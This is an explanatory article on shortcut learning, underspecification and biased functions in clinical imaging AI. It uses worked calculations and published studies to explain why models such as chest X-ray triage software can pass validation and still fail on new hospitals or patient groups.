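# Shortcut learning and biased functions in clinical AI: why models pass validation and fail in use

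## How a clinical AI model is built, tested and approved

Shortcut learning occurs when a machine-learning model reaches the right answers through a cue that only happened to accompany them in its training data. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as rules that score well on the usual tests but fail in harder conditions, including ordinary use. In medicine, the cue may be a metal token that staff at one hospital place in the frame of every X-ray, and a model that relies on it will miss disease or raise false alarms elsewhere. A related fault is the biased function, a learned rule whose errors fall mostly on particular patients.

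Shortcut learning and biased functions matter more as hospitals buy more clinical AI. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, had 1,430 AI-enabled devices on its public list at the end of 2025, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*. A model can pass the tests required for sale and still perform poorly on patients, largely because of how developers build and test it.

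Annalise Enterprise, made by the Sydney company Annalise-AI, is an ordinary example of such a product. It searches chest X-rays for five findings and moves suspicious images up the radiologist's reading list. One of the five is pneumothorax, air that has leaked into the space around the lung and can make it collapse. The FDA cleared the product in April 2025.

### Data, labels and training

In the clearance letter and summary that FDA (2025) released, Annalise-AI reports a training set of more than 750,000 chest X-ray studies, which trained radiologists labelled for the findings of interest. Labels are the answers the model learns from, and they are expensive to produce. For an earlier academic pneumothorax detector, radiologists looked through 13,292 images, of which 3,107 showed the condition (Taylor, Mielke and Mongan, 2018, *Automated detection of moderate and large pneumothorax on frontal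 chest X-rays*). Developers who cannot afford this often take labels from existing hospital records, such as written reports or billing codes.

The model is a convolutional neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable values that turns the pixels of an image into a score. During training, an algorithm compares each score with the image's label, adjusts the values slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this across the whole collection. The developers want the model to use a particular sign of disease, called the intended feature. For pneumothorax, this would be the thin line of the lung's edge with no lung markings beyond it. But the algorithm receives only images and labels, and any pattern that separates images labelled with the disease from those labelled without it will lower the error.

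### Held-out and external tests

Before training, developers usually split their data at random and set one part aside for a held-out test. The cases in this test are new to the model but come from the same source as the training cases. A good result shows that the model has done more than memorise its examples, but not which pattern it uses, because an incidental cue found throughout the training cases will also be found throughout the held-out cases.

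An external test uses cases from hospitals or periods that supplied no training data. Annalise-AI tested its software on 3,252 cases from four US hospital networks. At least two board-certified radiologists read each case, and a third settled disagreements. Their verdict was the reference standard, meaning the answer used to score the software. The company describes these cases as independent of the training set but does not list the hospitals that supplied the training images, so readers of the summary cannot confirm that the test was strictly external. Such gaps are normal in public summaries. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Enabled Medical Devices* (2023) explains that companies write most of these summaries and that the full submission often runs to thousands of pages.

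Researchers outside the company can also run external tests. *Diagnostic accuracy of a commercially available deep-learning algorithm in supine chest radiographs* tested a related product, Annalise CXR, on 1,404 trauma cases from one centre. All the patients had also had a CT scan within 24 hours, and the CT report served as the reference standard. This is a stricter test than comparison with radiologists who look at the same X-ray, because CT shows injuries that may not be visible on an X-ray. On the same set of images, the software did better than the radiologists' original reports at finding pneumothorax but worse at finding fractures of the collarbone, upper arm and shoulder blade.

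### What the performance figures mean

The software gives each image a score and flags the image if the score is above a threshold. At a threshold of 0.300, Annalise-AI measured a sensitivity of 95.0% and a specificity of 94.1% for pneumothorax. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the software flags, and specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the disease, which is what a radiologist needs to know when a flag appears.

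That last figure depends on prevalence, the share of patients who have the disease. The 2025 submission reused test cases from earlier submissions, including one for pneumothorax software cleared in 2022. The 2022 test set had 949 X-rays, of which 413 (about 44%) were positive, according to *AI/ML, Software as a Medical Device, Real-World Evidence*, a database from the consultancy Innolitics. A hospital that runs the software on every adult chest X-ray will see a far lower share. The table applies the same sensitivity and specificity to 1,000 patients at 44% prevalence and at an illustrative 2%.

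| Of 1,000 patients | Prevalence 44% | Prevalence 2% |
|---|---|---|
| With pneumothorax | 440 | 20 |
| flagged | 418 | 19 |
| missed | 22 | 1 |
| Without pneumothorax | 560 | 980 |
| flagged (false alarms) | 33 | 58 |
| not flagged | 527 | 922 |
| Sensitivity | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Specificity | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| Positive predictive value | 93% | 25% |

In the first column, 418 of 451 flags are right. In the second, 19 of 77 are. The software has not changed; there are simply many more healthy patients on whom it can be wrong. As a formula, with all quantities as fractions:

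positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

The table holds sensitivity and specificity fixed, which is a simplification. A population with less disease often has milder disease too, and mild cases are harder to detect.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. At 0.200, the sensitivity for pneumothorax rises to 97.1% and the specificity falls to 88.2%. At 0.400, the sensitivity is 90.7% and the specificity is 96.7%. For the 1,000 patients at 2% prevalence, the lower threshold produces about 116 false alarms and the higher one about 32, but the higher one misses roughly one more patient with pneumothorax.

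The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) sums up a model's performance over all thresholds. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves. AUROC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Annalise-AI reports 0.984 for pneumothorax. Like sensitivity and specificity, AUROC does not change when only the prevalence changes.

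AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not measure calibration. A model is well calibrated if half of the patients who score 0.5 have the disease, a fifth of those who score 0.2, and so on. Calibration suffers when prevalence changes. If a model is well calibrated at 44% prevalence, the odds of disease before anyone looks at the image are 44 to 56, or 0.79. A score of 0.5 means odds of 1, so the image has multiplied the odds by 1.27. At 2% prevalence the starting odds are about 0.020, and the same image raises them to 0.026. The model still gives a score of 0.5, but the patient's real chance of disease is about 2.5%. This matters less for triage software, which only sorts a queue, than for a tool that gives doctors a percentage to act on.

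A single accuracy figure is therefore an incomplete measure of a model's validity. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, treat validity as dependent on the intended use, the patients, prevalence, threshold, calibration and the reference standard.

### Permission to sell

FDA's *How to Study and Market Your Device* explains that the agency places each device in one of three risk classes, which largely determines its route to market. Most moderate-risk (class II) devices take the 510(k) route. The company must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on sale, in intended use, technology and, where needed, performance. FDA then issues a clearance. Annalise-AI named its own earlier triage product as the predicate. The two products covered different findings and used different AI models, but the company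 argued that these differences raised no new questions of safety. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* stresses that a 510(k) does not require prospective testing on people.

The De Novo route is for a new kind of device that has no predicate but whose risks FDA can manage with the controls for the lower classes. Once FDA grants a De Novo request, other companies can use that device as a predicate for their own 510(k) submissions. PolicyRisk's *FDA Eases Path for AI Radiology Tools* describes a recent De Novo order, effective in June 2026, for software that uses machine learning to take measurements from radiology images.

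Premarket approval, the strictest route, applies to class III devices, which sustain life, are implanted or could pose an unreasonable risk of harm. The company has to supply valid scientific evidence that the device is safe and effective, without relying on a predicate. Few AI products take this route. FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* counted 1,247 devices on an earlier list, of which 1,195 had come through 510(k), 36 through De Novo and 16 through premarket approval. The 510(k) share was still 96% on the list to the end of 2025. The company Harrison.ai petitioned FDA to exempt several types of radiology software, including triage software like Annalise Enterprise, from the 510(k) requirement under certain conditions. FDA refused in April 2026, as Carey reported in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*.

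In the European Union, the manufacturer, not a central agency, declares that its product meets the EU's Medical Device Regulation. It then puts the CE mark on the product and may sell it in every member state. For all but the lowest-risk software, a notified body must first examine the manufacturer's quality system and technical documents. A notified body is an independent organisation that a national government has designated to do this.

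Some software reaches American hospitals without taking any of these routes. A 2016 law excluded certain decision-support programs from the definition of a device, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets that law. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the full text, lists four conditions that a program must meet to be excluded: it must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work from medical information, it must support a health professional's decision, and it must let that professional review the basis for its recommendation. Annalise Enterprise fails the first condition, so it is a device. A program that estimates long-term heart risk from weight, smoking and blood tests may not need FDA review, but FDA still intends to oversee one that predicts a heart attack within 24 hours. Oversight has been looser in practice. Hundreds of US hospitals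 adopted a sepsis warning score, built into Epic's health-records software, that FDA had not reviewed. Hospitals also write their own models. According to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb wants Congress to create separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use.

### In the hospital

Once a hospital installs Annalise Enterprise, the software collects each new chest X-ray from the image archive, scores it and sends any flag to the radiologists' worklist. In the company's bench test, this took about 42 seconds. A radiologist still reads every image, and the software never lowers an image's priority. But when flagged images jump ahead, a patient whose pneumothorax the software has missed waits longer than before. And if three in four flags are false, as in the second column of the table, staff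 may stop hurrying to look at them.

### Three faults that can occur separately

In clinical AI, a shortcut is a decision rule that works on data like the training data but fails when an incidental cue no longer accompanies the disease. Geirhos and colleagues cite a pneumonia detector that did well on X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. The model had learned to recognise the hospital system, and its predictions relied heavily on the share of patients with pneumonia in each system.

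A biased function is a learned input-to-output rule whose errors fall systematically on one group of patients or one kind of case, whatever the cause. The group need not be demographic. For example, Annalise-AI cautions that its software may have lower specificity for pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) when the lining of the lung is scarred or thickened. If so, people with old lung disease would get more false alarms.

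Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it is used on. The company tested effusion detection on patients who were upright or lying on their backs, and warns that results may differ for patients lying face down. An intensive care unit that turns ventilated patients face down would produce such images. If the training set also lacked them, using the model in that unit would be a clear case of distribution shift.

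Any of these can occur without the others. The pneumonia detector relied on a shortcut from the day training ended, but its accuracy would have looked fine as long as X-rays kept coming from the same hospitals in the same proportions. Software that mistakes a scarred lining for fluid may be looking at the right part of the image, and it will make that error even in the hospitals that supplied its training data. The fall in prevalence from 44% to 2% is a shift that sharply lowers the positive predictive value of even a sound rule.

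A model can also have a shortcut and a biased function at once. Doctors often treat a pneumothorax with a chest drain, a tube that shows up on later X-rays. A model that relied on the tube to detect pneumothorax would miss untreated patients, the ones triage is meant to find. Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, looked for this kind of weakness by measuring a commercial model's performance separately in subgroups, including patients with a drain.

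A lower AUROC at a second hospital does not by itself show why the model performs worse there. To demonstrate a shortcut, an investigator has to vary the cue while the disease stays the same and observe a change in the model's score. Counting errors by subgroup is enough to demonstrate a biased function.

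## Why a shortcut passes a held-out test

A held-out test leaves any incidental cue in place, so a model that relies only on the cue can score as well as one that detects the disease.

### Four nested classes of decision rule

Geirhos and colleagues describe four classes of decision rule, each inside the one before. A decision rule is any fixed way of turning an input into an answer, so every trained network is one. The first class contains all possible rules, most of them useless. The second contains the rules that answer the training cases correctly, and the third contains those that also answer the held-out cases correctly. The rules in the fourth class also use the intended feature and keep working when conditions change. The table gives an example of each class for pneumothorax, in an imagined dataset where almost every patient with the condition already has a chest drain.

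| Kind of rule | Training cases | Held-out cases | Patients without a drain | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useless | fails | fails | fails | Flag every image that shows a rib |
| Overfitted | works | fails | fails | Flag only the exact images that had the label in training |
| Shortcut | works | works | fails | Flag every image that shows a drain |
| Intended | works | works | works | Flag every image with a visible lung edge and no markings beyond it |

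A held-out test weeds out useless and overfitted rules. It does nothing to separate the drain from the lung edge.

Geirhos and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In every training image, the stars were at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. At least three rules solve this task: sort by shape, by number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or by location. All three also work on held-out images made in the same way. The network turned out to use location, and its accuracy dropped to the level of guessing when the researchers moved the shapes. Most people would call shape the right answer, but the images and labels give no reason to prefer it to the other two rules.

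The argument about stars and moons applies to any two rules. Suppose that two rules give different answers on a share δ of the cases from a source. Their accuracies on that source differ by at most δ. If δ is zero, no test on cases from that source can tell the rules apart, whatever its size or performance measure. If the rules disagree on one image in 1,000, their accuracies differ by at most 0.1 percentage points, and a test with 3,000 images contains about three that can distinguish them. Two rules that disagree often can still have the same accuracy if each is wrong equally often on different patients.

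### Two hospitals and one cue

A small calculation shows how well a useless rule can score. Two hospitals each send 1,000 scans. At hospital A, 30% of the patients have the disease, and at hospital B, 2% do. The model uses only a mark that identifies the hospital and none of the anatomy. It scores every scan from A above the threshold and every scan from B below it. The last column shows the same model's results after the two prevalences are swapped.

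| | A 30%, B 2% | A 2%, B 30% |
|---|---|---|
| With the disease, at A and B | 300 and 20 | 20 and 300 |
| Without the disease, at A and B | 700 and 980 | 980 and 700 |
| Sensitivity | 300/320 = 0.9375 | 20/320 = 0.0625 |
| Specificity | 980/1,680 = 0.583 | 700/1,680 = 0.417 |
| Pooled AUROC | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| AUROC within either hospital | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With only two possible scores, many pairs of patients tie, and AUROC counts a tie as half. A random patient with the disease outscores a random patient without it when the first comes from hospital A and the second from hospital B, which has a probability of 0.9375 × 0.583 = 0.547. The probability that both come from the same hospital, and so tie, is 0.427. The AUROC is therefore 0.547 + 0.427/2 = 0.76. Within one hospital every pair ties, so the AUROC is 0.5.

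The model cannot detect the disease, but a developer who pools the 2,000 scans and holds out a random subset for testing will measure an AUROC of about 0.76 on that subset, which looks like modest ability. If the specialist clinic that attracted the sick patients moves from A to B, the model will rank patients worse than chance.

Splitting the result by hospital would have exposed the model's reliance on the hospital as a cue without any new data, so part of the problem is reporting a single pooled figure. But this split is possible only if someone recorded each patient's hospital and thought it might be a cue. Each hospital must also have patients with and without the disease.

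### More data of the same kind

A larger test set in the original proportions gives a more precise estimate of the same AUROC, which does not measure how well the model detects the disease. The 95% confidence interval around the AUROC of 0.76 runs from about 0.74 to 0.78 with 2,000 test scans, and from about 0.759 to 0.762 with 200,000.

Adding training scans from the same two hospitals leaves the cue as useful as before, because the 30% and 2% figures don't change. Geirhos and colleagues likewise argue that very large datasets usually still contain many opportunities for shortcuts.

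Adding training data from another hospital can even introduce a cue. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used four public chest X-ray collections, in which the share of images labelled with pneumothorax ranged from 0.31% to 9.25%. For each of nine labels, they trained some models on one collection and others on that collection plus a second, then tested both versions on patients from both hospitals. They measured accuracy separately for the sick and healthy patients at each hospital and kept the lowest of the four results. In 47 of 108 comparisons, adding the second collection reduced this lowest accuracy, even though the collection came from one of the two hospitals in the test.

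In 37 of those 47 cases, accuracy rose for patients who could be classified correctly from their hospital alone and fell for the others. A hospital shortcut would produce this pattern, so it is strong evidence of one, but Compton and colleagues inferred the shortcut from groups of patients and did not alter the cue in individual images. In the other 61 comparisons, the worst-served group did no worse with the extra data than without it.

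### Structural conflict and underspecification

The model that reads only the hospital is an extreme case. A more realistic one uses both the hospital and a real sign of disease. Suppose that the sign appears in 80% of patients with the disease and in 20% of those without it, at both hospitals. A model that uses the sign alone has an AUROC of 0.80. A model that combines the sign with the hospital can give each patient the correct probability of disease:

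| | Sign present | Sign absent |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A (prevalence 30%) | 63% | 10% |
| Hospital B (prevalence 2%) | 8% | 0.5% |

Ranking patients by these probabilities gives a pooled AUROC of 0.89. No model that uses only the sign can match this, so a developer who selects for held-out performance will choose the model that also uses the hospital. That model ranks a patient at B who has the sign below a patient at A who does not. If the two hospitals' prevalences swap, its AUROC falls to 0.37, while the AUROC of the model that uses only the sign stays at 0.80.

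When the best-scoring model has to use the cue, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call it a structural conflict. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, they contrast this with underspecification. Often the image contains enough information to determine the label without any cue. A sound model then scores as well as any other, but the problem is underspecified because the training procedure has no way to select that model.

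Their formal account starts with a class of models F, which contains everything that a given design could represent. P is the distribution that the training cases come from, X is an input such as a scan, and Y is its label. A loss function ℓ assigns a penalty to each prediction, larger for worse predictions. The risk of a model f is its average penalty over P:

R_P(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], with (X, Y) drawn from P

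Training searches for a model with low risk, and a held-out test estimates the risk of the model it finds. The near-optimal set F* contains the models in F that the procedure could return and whose risk is about as low as possible. D'Amour and colleagues do not fix how close is close enough, but with a small tolerance ε the condition is:

R_P(f) ≤ (lowest risk in F) + ε

A procedure is underspecified when F* contains many models. This is a problem only when the models behave differently on another distribution, such as the patients of a new hospital. In that case, the held-out score can't be used to choose between them.

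The simplest example from D'Amour and colleagues is an epidemic model with no neural network. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. If β is 0.3 per day and D is ten, growth is 0.2 per day. Growth is the same if β is 0.4 and D is five, so both pairs fit the early case counts equally well. In their simulation, parameter values that fitted the early data identically led to predicted peaks that were orders of magnitude apart.

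The two failures call for different remedies. In a structural conflict, the sound model has a worse held-out score, so developers must change the data or accept the lower score. Under underspecification, F* already contains a sound model, and an additional requirement could select it without lowering the held-out score. When the best score requires the cue, two models from the same procedure should share the same defect, whereas models from an underspecified procedure should differ from each other outside the training distribution. D'Amour and colleagues set out to measure these differences.

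### Ten models from one procedure

The researchers trained the same model several times, changing only an arbitrary detail. This was usually the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the network's starting values. They checked that the resulting models had nearly equal held-out scores, then compared them on a stress test, which shows whether a model behaves as required when one specified thing changes.

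In one genetic study, researchers built 1,000 models to predict pressure inside the eye from genetic variants. Many variants occur together so regularly that any one in a cluster can stand in for the rest, and each model used a different set of stand-ins. The models performed similarly on British test subjects, but their performance varied far more on people whom the study classed as non-British. The rank correlation between the two results was only 0.135, so choosing the best model on the British test would have been little help in finding a good one for the other group.

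One medical imaging experiment used a network that detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, in photographs of the back of the eye. The network was trained first on ordinary photographs, then on retinal images from the United States and India. Ten versions were made, which differed only in the random starting values for this last stage. The standard test had 3,712 images, and the stress test had 287 images from a type of camera absent from the training data.

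The ten AUROCs varied more on the unseen camera than on the standard test. Some extra variation is expected because the unseen-camera set was smaller. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so a result from 287 images is roughly 3.6 times as noisy as one from 3,712. D'Amour and colleagues therefore compared the two standard deviations with a test that allowed for sampling error. They obtained z = 2.47 and a one-sided p of 0.007, so sample size alone is unlikely to explain the difference. They also plotted calibration curves for two of the models. The curves nearly coincided for each of the four familiar camera types but clearly differed for the new one.

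This is good evidence that the training procedure did not determine how the models would behave on a new camera. It comes from one unseen camera type and ten training runs, and it does not identify which image features any of the models relied on. In the previous section's terms, it shows unstable performance under a distribution shift but does not demonstrate a shortcut.

The skin experiment provides weaker evidence. The team trained ten versions of a network that identifies skin conditions from photographs, again with different random starting values. They measured accuracy separately for each skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I (palest) to type VI (darkest). For some skin types, accuracy varied more between models than it did overall. To check whether small samples could explain this, they shuffled the skin-type labels among the images many times and counted how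 often the shuffled labels produced as much variation.

| Skin type | Test images | p |
|---|---|---|
| II | 437 | 0.29 |
| III | 2,619 | 0.54 |
| IV | 798 | 0.03 |
| V | 109 | 0.42 |

Only skin type IV stands out. D'Amour and colleagues call these results exploratory and attribute the variation in the other three types largely or wholly to sampling noise. Their caution is justified, because with four independent comparisons and no real effect, the chance of at least one p-value of 0.03 or lower is about 11%. The experiment is little more than a reason to check whether retraining changes a model's accuracy for particular skin types.

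The team found similar instability in language models and in a model that predicts kidney injury from health records. The unwanted behaviour need not involve a new site or a particular patient group. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) studies underspecification in a prostate cancer model by looking for cases where changing a single input moves the predicted risk in the wrong direction.

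Random seeds can also affect the held-out score. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra, 2025) collects results from medical imaging studies that had retrained the same model several times. The standard deviation of the performance score between runs ranged from 0.002 to 0.024. In simulated comparisons of two methods, with an assumed standard deviation of 0.01, a claim of superiority based on a lead of about one percentage point was likely to be false, however large the test set was. The underlying studies had only a few hundred cases each, and Sanchez and colleagues expect less variation with larger datasets, though perhaps not within subgroups.

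### Why training favours some cues

Underspecification explains how training can produce a model that relies on a shortcut, but not why this happens so often. If training picked from F* at random, sound models would turn up in proportion to their number. In practice, several features of training favour particular kinds of cue.

Geirhos and colleagues list four influences on what a network learns: its architecture, training data, loss function and optimisation method. The stars and moons example shows the effect of architecture. A convolutional network, which applies the same filters across the whole image, could not have used location as easily. Cross-entropy, the usual loss function for classification, leaves a network little more to learn once a simple cue separates the classes.

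Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish two properties of a cue in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. Predictivity is how reliably the cue indicates the label. Availability is how easily a network can extract the cue from the input. They varied these properties independently in artificial data with two cues. They then compared each trained network with the statistically optimal classifier for the same data, because even that classifier may make some use of a shortcut. Networks relied on the more available cue more than the optimal classifier did, and when the difference in availability was large enough, they did so even though the cue was less predictive. This bias was stronger in deeper networks.

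In one version of Hermann and colleagues' experiment, each image contained a circle and a square whose colours helped predict the label. When the circle was larger, ResNet-18, a standard image network, relied too heavily on its colour, even when the square's colour was the better guide. They did not test medical images, but if this carries over to X-rays, a network would tend to favour a difference in exposure across the whole image over the thin line of a collapsed lung's edge.

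A network can rely on a shortcut even when the training data include a perfect sign of disease, which would be enough to reach zero training error. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a simple linear model trained on 1,000 cases, each with 300 input values. One value always matched the label. Another was ten times as large but matched the label in only 90% of cases, and the rest were noise. The model classified every training case correctly, but its accuracy was below 40% on new cases in which the larger value matched the label only 10% of the time.

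Standard training drives a linear model towards the smallest weights that give every case a margin of at least 1, where the margin measures how far the case lies on the correct side of the decision boundary. A cue of size 10 needs a weight of only 0.1 to produce that margin, whereas a sign of size 1 needs a weight of 1, so using the cue keeps the weights small. The cue gives the wrong answer for about 100 training cases, and the model gets these exceptions right by using the noise in their other values, in effect memorising them. New exceptions have different noise, so memorising the old ones does not help. Puli and colleagues prove that this happens when the exceptions are few, the cue is large enough and there are enough noisy inputs.

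Hermann and colleagues, by contrast, found little bias in linear models, probably because their artificial data had no spare noise that a model could use to memorise exceptions. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, analyse simplified networks in which the remaining error on each feature shrinks over training time t in proportion to e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the feature. A feature with ten times the λ takes a tenth of the time to learn. A cue shared by most training cases has a large λ. Lim and colleagues also show that such a cue can keep a larger influence on the output after training, even when the training method limits the margins, so the margin is not the whole explanation.

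A cue that the network learns early can also hinder it from learning others. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning (2026)* reviews earlier work on this effect, known as gradient starvation, in which the trained network responds less to one feature the stronger another is.

Researchers disagree about which visual features networks rely on in practice. Geirhos and colleagues cited experiments in which networks classified objects by surface texture and largely ignored their shape, using images such as one with the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that such images also spread the texture over the background, which gives texture an unfair advantage. They instead removed one kind of information at a time. A standard network kept 80% of its accuracy when they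 suppressed texture, but only 28% when they cut the image into small patches and shuffled them, which destroys local shape. In medical imaging, the models depended most on colour. These results weaken the claim about texture but don't affect the four classes of rule, since a shortcut can use any kind of feature.

### When more data changes the rule

More data can sometimes help, according to the same line of research. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. The total length for a rule is the number of bits needed to describe it, plus the number of training cases N multiplied by the extra bits per case that its imperfect predictions require. A simple rule takes few bits to describe but needs more extra bits per case, so its advantage fades as N grows.

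Some invented figures show the consequence:

| Rule | Bits to describe it | Extra bits per case | Cheapest when N is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude cue alone | 100 | 0.5 | below 3,000 |
| Sign of disease alone | 1,000 | 0.2 | 3,000 to 90,000 |
| Sign plus subtle hospital cues | 10,000 | 0.1 | above 90,000 |

If the crude cue is less predictive than the sign of disease, more data from the same source moves the model from the cue to the sign, up to a point. Beyond that point, more data moves the model towards hospital cues that are hard to learn but improve the score, though only when those cues add information that the sign lacks, as in a structural conflict. In the calculation with the model that reads only the hospital, extra data could not help because the rule was fixed. A real network in training might abandon that rule if it had enough scans and they contained a better sign.

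Marty and colleagues tested their theory on images of handwritten digits with added colours and small watermarks as cues. Across their experiments, there was a correlation of 0.976 between the predicted and observed dataset sizes at which networks switched from one feature to another. The theory assumes that competing rules use entirely separate features. In a chest X-ray, many partly informative features overlap, so developers cannot yet use the theory to work out how many images would be enough, or too many.

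## Medical images that carry traces of the hospital, the equipment and earlier care

A medical image shows part of the patient's body but also contains traces of the hospital, the machine, the patient's position and any treatment already under way. Staff decide many of these based on how ill the patient is, so the traces often correlate with the label and a model can use them as shortcuts.

### The hospital and the scanner

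Hospitals use different X-ray machines, exposure settings, image processing and file compression, which leave small differences in the pixels. These differences have nothing to do with a patient's lungs, but they help predict the label if one hospital treats sicker patients than another, or if it labels doubtful cases as disease and the other does not.

The pneumonia detector that Geirhos and colleagues cited comes from an early study of this problem, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018). Zech, Badgeley and colleagues gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained DenseNet-121, a standard convolutional network, separately on NIH images, Mount Sinai images and both together, and kept the Indiana images for external testing.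 The table gives the AUROC of each model.

| Training images | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Within each hospital, the model trained on the combined data did about as well as the model trained on that hospital alone. Its apparent gain, to a pooled AUROC of 0.931, came from the difference in prevalence, as in the earlier calculation with two hospitals. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of images had a pneumonia label, against 1.2% at NIH. In roughly 73% of the pairs that the pooled AUROC compares, recognising the hospital is enough to rank the two patients correctly. A rule that used only each hospital's average pneumonia rate had a pooled AUROC of 0.861.

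The two hospitals differed partly in their patients. Most Mount Sinai images came from portable machines, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. Mount Sinai's labelling was also more liberal, since an image counted as positive if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. Recognising the hospital therefore helped a model predict the labels partly because of how they were assigned.

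In Indiana, the combined model's AUROC was 0.815, higher than either single-hospital model achieved there. The extra data therefore did no visible harm, although Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia and the confidence intervals are wide. But a buyer who relied on the pooled test would expect the model to perform better in Indiana than it did. With the threshold set to catch at least 95% of pneumonia cases, its specificity was 70.6% on the pooled test and 23.0% in Indiana, where it would have flagged about three-quarters of the images without pneumonia.

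To test whether the difference in prevalence was responsible, Zech and colleagues built five artificial datasets. Each had 10,000 patients per hospital and an overall pneumonia prevalence of 5%. The datasets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals.

| Prevalence at Mount Sinai | Prevalence at NIH | AUROC, pooled test | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
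| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The pooled score rose as the hospital became a better guide to the label, whichever hospital had more pneumonia. This is strong evidence of a hospital shortcut, although the researchers changed the make-up of the training data rather than the cue in individual images. The accompanying fall in Indiana is less certain because the 95% intervals for the first row (0.552 to 0.730) and the balanced row (0.645 to 0.819) overlap.

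A separate network trained to identify the hospital was correct for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. The metal tokens that mark the patient's left or right side made this much easier, but cropping them out would not have solved the problem. In a sample of 100 NIH images, each divided into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty.

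Such traces remain even when a model is built for a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error in 6,254 test images. The two areas used machines from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they inspected the images by hand. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). If the hospital moved one of these machines to another department, a model that relied on its traces would give patients there the wrong baseline risk.

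Splitting results by recorded attributes, such as hospital or department, can catch some of these faults. But *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that this method misses unrecorded differences in the image signal.

### Markers, text and datasets from separate sources

Radiographers place an L or R in the frame to show the left or right side of the body. Hospitals use different styles of letter, and people who publish an X-ray often add arrows or text. Within one hospital, the style of a marker is usually a poor guide to disease, but it became a very good one in early COVID-19 research because many developers took their positive and negative images from different places.

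DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced the practice of taking positive and negative images from different sources to see what models trained this way learn. Their first dataset took all its positive images from one collection, 408 COVID-19 images mostly from journal figures and websites, and all its negative images from ChestX-ray14, NIH's public collection of 112,120 X-rays. A model that recognised only the source would have an AUROC of 1 on a held-out test from this dataset. Splitting the results by source would not reveal this shortcut, because neither source has both kinds of patient.

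Models trained on the mixed-source dataset lost half of their predictive performance on images from the Valencia region of Spain. DeGrave and colleagues then trained models on the Valencia images and tested them on the mixed-source ones. They expected better results because the Valencia images all came from one region and one research team, but the models again did well on held-out images and badly on external ones. The positive and negative Valencia images still came from separate collections, which covered different years. The negatives were from a single hospital and the positives were from several.

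A drop in performance on external images can have other causes, and the researchers tested three. Simpler networks showed the same drop, so excess complexity did not explain it. Training a model to detect COVID-19 alone, without 14 other findings, did not help. Journal figures might also have shown more obvious disease than ordinary hospital images, but the drop remained when the researchers counted a Valencia image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

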